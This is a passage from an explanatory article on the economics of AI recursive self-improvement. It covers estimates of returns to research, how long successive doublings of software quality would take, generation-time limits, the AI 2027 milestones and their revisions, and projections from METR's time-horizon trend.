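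The estimates fall much further if only AI labour can grow. With two-thirds of the weight on computing and a fixed supply of chips for experiments, Ho and Whitfill calculate that *r* should be divided by three, which puts all their central estimates below 1, at roughly 0.3 to 0.6. This assumes that extra labour can make up for some of the missing experiments. If it can't, a larger AI workforce eventually stops helping, whatever the value of *r*.

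So the estimates show that full automation could plausibly cause an explosion if experiments are not a serious limit, but not that it would. Tadepalli's separate model is similarly inconclusive, with 49% of the simulated cases meeting both conditions for acceleration.

### How long would each doubling take?

Chan and colleagues used the estimates based on papers to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. If AI labour grows in proportion to software quality *A*, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A* raised to the power λ − β, which is 0.39.

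Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months as the length of the first, based on recent improvements in training efficiency. The next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

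4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Now suppose λ − β is −0.2, as it would be if λ were 0.81 and β were still 1.01. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^−0.2, or about 0.87, so the next one takes 15% longer. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and the next three take 5.2, 5.9 and 6.8 months. The growth rate halves after five doublings, or about two and a half years. Software still improves, but nine doublings take more than six years.

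The table compares these cases with two others. All four begin with a doubling that takes 4.5 months.

| λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Growth rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% | 28 months | 2.4 times |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 100% | 41 months | Unchanged |
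| 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 115% | 75 months | 0.29 times |

The first two rows have the same *r*, but progress accelerates much more slowly in the second, where a tenfold increase in the growth rate takes about 44 months. Whether progress accelerates depends on *r*, but how quickly depends on the difference between λ and β.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, while economists usually keep λ at or below 1 in their models to allow for duplicated work. If experiments limit progress as in Ho and Whitfill's correction, λ falls to about 0.47, and each doubling takes 46% longer than the last. The same historical data can therefore support either a tenfold acceleration in 17 months or a rapid slowdown.

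The 17 months also begin only once AI has taken over all the research. The calculation starts from today's pace, but adding millions of AI researchers would probably raise the pace at once, which could make the true time shorter. Limits on data, experiments and training time could make it longer.

Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that full automation could cause a software-driven intelligence explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guessed that there is about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. These are years of total progress at recent rates, from both better software and more computing power. In the calculation above, software quality doubles nearly eight times in the last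 12 of the 17 months. That equals about three years of software progress at today's pace, but less than three years of total progress.

Forecasters were more cautious about whether such an acceleration would come soon. In a METR study from August 2025, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, experts gave a median probability of 20% that growth in effective computing power (hardware and software gains combined) would triple by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8%. Both groups answered before most of the recent progress in AI agents.

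### The time between generations

These calculations treat progress as continuous, but an AI has to finish an improvement before the improved system can start on the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls the length of each round the generation time and argues that most models neglect it.

Suppose every generation doubles software quality. The first takes 12 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before it. The total time (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... months) never exceeds 24 months, so infinitely many generations would fit into two years. If no generation can take less than a month, however, the fifth and all later ones take one month each. From then on, software quality doubles every month, a 4,096-fold improvement each year, but the growth rate no longer increases.

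Progress could keep accelerating if each generation brought a bigger improvement than the last. But Ord shows that it could never become infinite within a finite time unless the generation time fell towards zero quickly enough, which he considers highly unlikely. Eth and Davidson, for example, examined systems that speed up the training of their successors, but the time saved would eventually approach a limit.

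The time between generations varies widely across kinds of self-improvement. An agent may rewrite its harness in seconds, while a better pre-training method takes months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord predicts that the fastest loops would soon run out of improvements if the rest of the system stayed the same.

A fairly weak agent may be able to improve a harness, as AIDE² did, but redesigning pre-training probably takes more ability and certainly takes more time. Self-improvement may therefore start with harness changes, which are the fastest to make, but the gains from them may also run out first.

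Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. AI progress first grows at a steady rate set by human researchers. The rate then rises as AI takes over more work and shortens each generation. When generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes steady again at a much higher rate, and finally it levels off as the systems approach some limit. A low minimum ability would make the second phase start earlier, but it would not determine how short the generations eventually become or where progress stops.

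This makes it hard to recognize an explosion from early measurements. If AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, progress would be accelerating, but this pattern would not necessarily lead to infinite growth. Measurements over a limited period also can't show how long the acceleration will last. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for post-training on tasks with checkable answers.

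Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

### How close are current gains to sustaining themselves?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham wrote with eight other economists, estimates whether today's AI helps enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The condition multiplies three quantities:

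return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better software > 1

They assume that software efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, so the first quantity, the return, is 1. They estimate the third from past data on computing power, which suggest that making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second quantity must therefore be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

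Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points. With a return of 1, research effort must also triple for software to keep improving at the same rate, so those seven points must make research about three times as productive.

The economists compared this 15% threshold with the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). That is well below the threshold, so on this calculation current progress is not yet self-sustaining.

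The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The fourfold figure came from staff using Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The calculation also averages over a period when AI was becoming more helpful. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 20%, the last eight would have to raise it another 3.3-fold to reach the fourfold total, which is about 16% per point. The average could therefore be 9% per point even if the most recent gains had passed the threshold.

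The threshold could also be much lower. Anson Ho, whose work the economists cite, estimates that software efficiency improves tenfold a year across all stages of development, not threefold. Using his figure and changing nothing else would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the average gain of 9%. But the economists' figure for research inputs leaves out most of the recent growth in AI labour, and including it would raise the threshold.

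In METR's 2026 update, *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Cunningham and his co-authors do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon, because each gain in AI capability seems to help research more than the last. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

Anthropic's staff had informally reported a twelvefold gain by November, but that doesn't establish a gain of more than 15% per point. It would exceed that rate only if the models they used scored less than about 18 points above the starting model.

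### Faster AI research without broad ability

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. In its model, narrow capabilities alone can sustain an acceleration in software efficiency, so the feedback loop does not require AI to get better at everything.

AI might become far better at programming, mathematics and making training cheaper, because it can check its own results in those areas. It might improve much more slowly at work that depends on scarce data or on judging what a customer needs. Software progress could then accelerate sharply while most office work changed little, and Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, which is based on economic growth, would miss the early stages.

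This is the clearest case where the throughput view would be right about the start of a takeoff, but AI would not necessarily surpass people at everything soon afterward. Chan and colleagues note that such uneven progress could give society more time to respond. But a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, and its progress could then spread quickly to other kinds of work.

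If the generality view is right, the first system able to take over AI research would also be valuable for many other jobs. Its owner could earn money from those jobs and spend it on more chips and data, which would support further progress. A high minimum ability could therefore delay the takeoff but provide more resources for it once it began.

### The milestones in AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a takeoff that begins with a narrow skill. Its supporting forecast had four milestones, each with an assumed speedup in AI software progress compared with human researchers alone.

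| Milestone | Ability | Assumed speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best engineers' coding work, faster and in many copies | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for all AI research | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far exceeds the best people at AI research | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far exceeds the best people at every kind of mental work | 2,000 times |

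In this sequence, an AI that can only code starts the takeoff. The takeoff requires research taste at the second milestone, and broad superiority comes last.

A commenter on the AI newsletter Interconnects, who thinks a rapid intelligence explosion is likely, summarized the argument for the first step, from superhuman coders to a superhuman AI researcher. People working without AI might need about five years to complete this step. At five times that pace, it would take one year. If the speed-up rose steadily from 5 to 25 times as the work proceeded, it would take about six months.

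The argument therefore depends on two guesses: how much work separates the milestones and how much AI speeds up that work. If people needed 20 years instead of five to develop AI with research taste, the same speed-ups would shorten the work to about two years. If a superhuman coder only doubled the speed of research, because people or chips limited the rest of the work, even the original five years of work would take more than two years at the initial pace. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improve 1.9 times as fast as before includes gains from computing power, so it can't be compared directly with the scenario's figures for software.

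The project has since revised its method. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the process into automating coding, automating research taste, and the intelligence explosion. It still distinguishes an AI that can carry out research from one that can also choose what research to do.

AI Futures Project's new coding milestone is the "Automated Coder". AI reaches it when a company developing advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

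The latest revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimates that events are moving about 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. The scenario predicted superhuman coders in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70–90% of that pace, they would arrive between about June and the end of 2027. This range is earlier than Kokotajlo's own forecast, so he evidently does not expect progress to continue at a constant fraction of the scenario's speed.

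The update also lowered the estimated probability of a very fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project now accounts for the training that companies need to do before they can use a software improvement, the kind of delay Ord describes. Its dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause or strict regulation would make those dates later.

### What the time-horizon trend can predict

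Many forecasts of automated research rely on METR's time horizon. Chan and colleagues report that at first it doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. Extending the recent trend, they tentatively expect that by the middle of 2028 AI will complete research projects that take experts several months.

Small differences in the doubling time lead to very different forecasts. The table starts from a time horizon of 16 hours in April 2026, METR's minimum estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, and projects it to June 2028 at three rates, including the 131-day doubling time that Tadepalli used.

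| Time horizon doubles every | Time horizon in June 2028 | Equivalent for a full-time worker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 210 hours | 5 weeks |
| 131 days | 1,050 hours | 6 months |
| 3 months | 6,500 hours | More than 3 years |

The starting point is uncertain too. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, METR's current test can't estimate horizons beyond 16 hours, far short of the months-long projects in these forecasts.

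A long time horizon also doesn't show that an AI has every ability research requires. Ord compares the measure to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If an AI stopped making mistakes on tasks like those in METR's test, its time horizon would become infinite, but it might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas. It might also be slow or expensive to run. The trend is stronger evidence that agents will soon handle longer, well-defined projects than it is evidence that each generation of AI will develop the next one faster.
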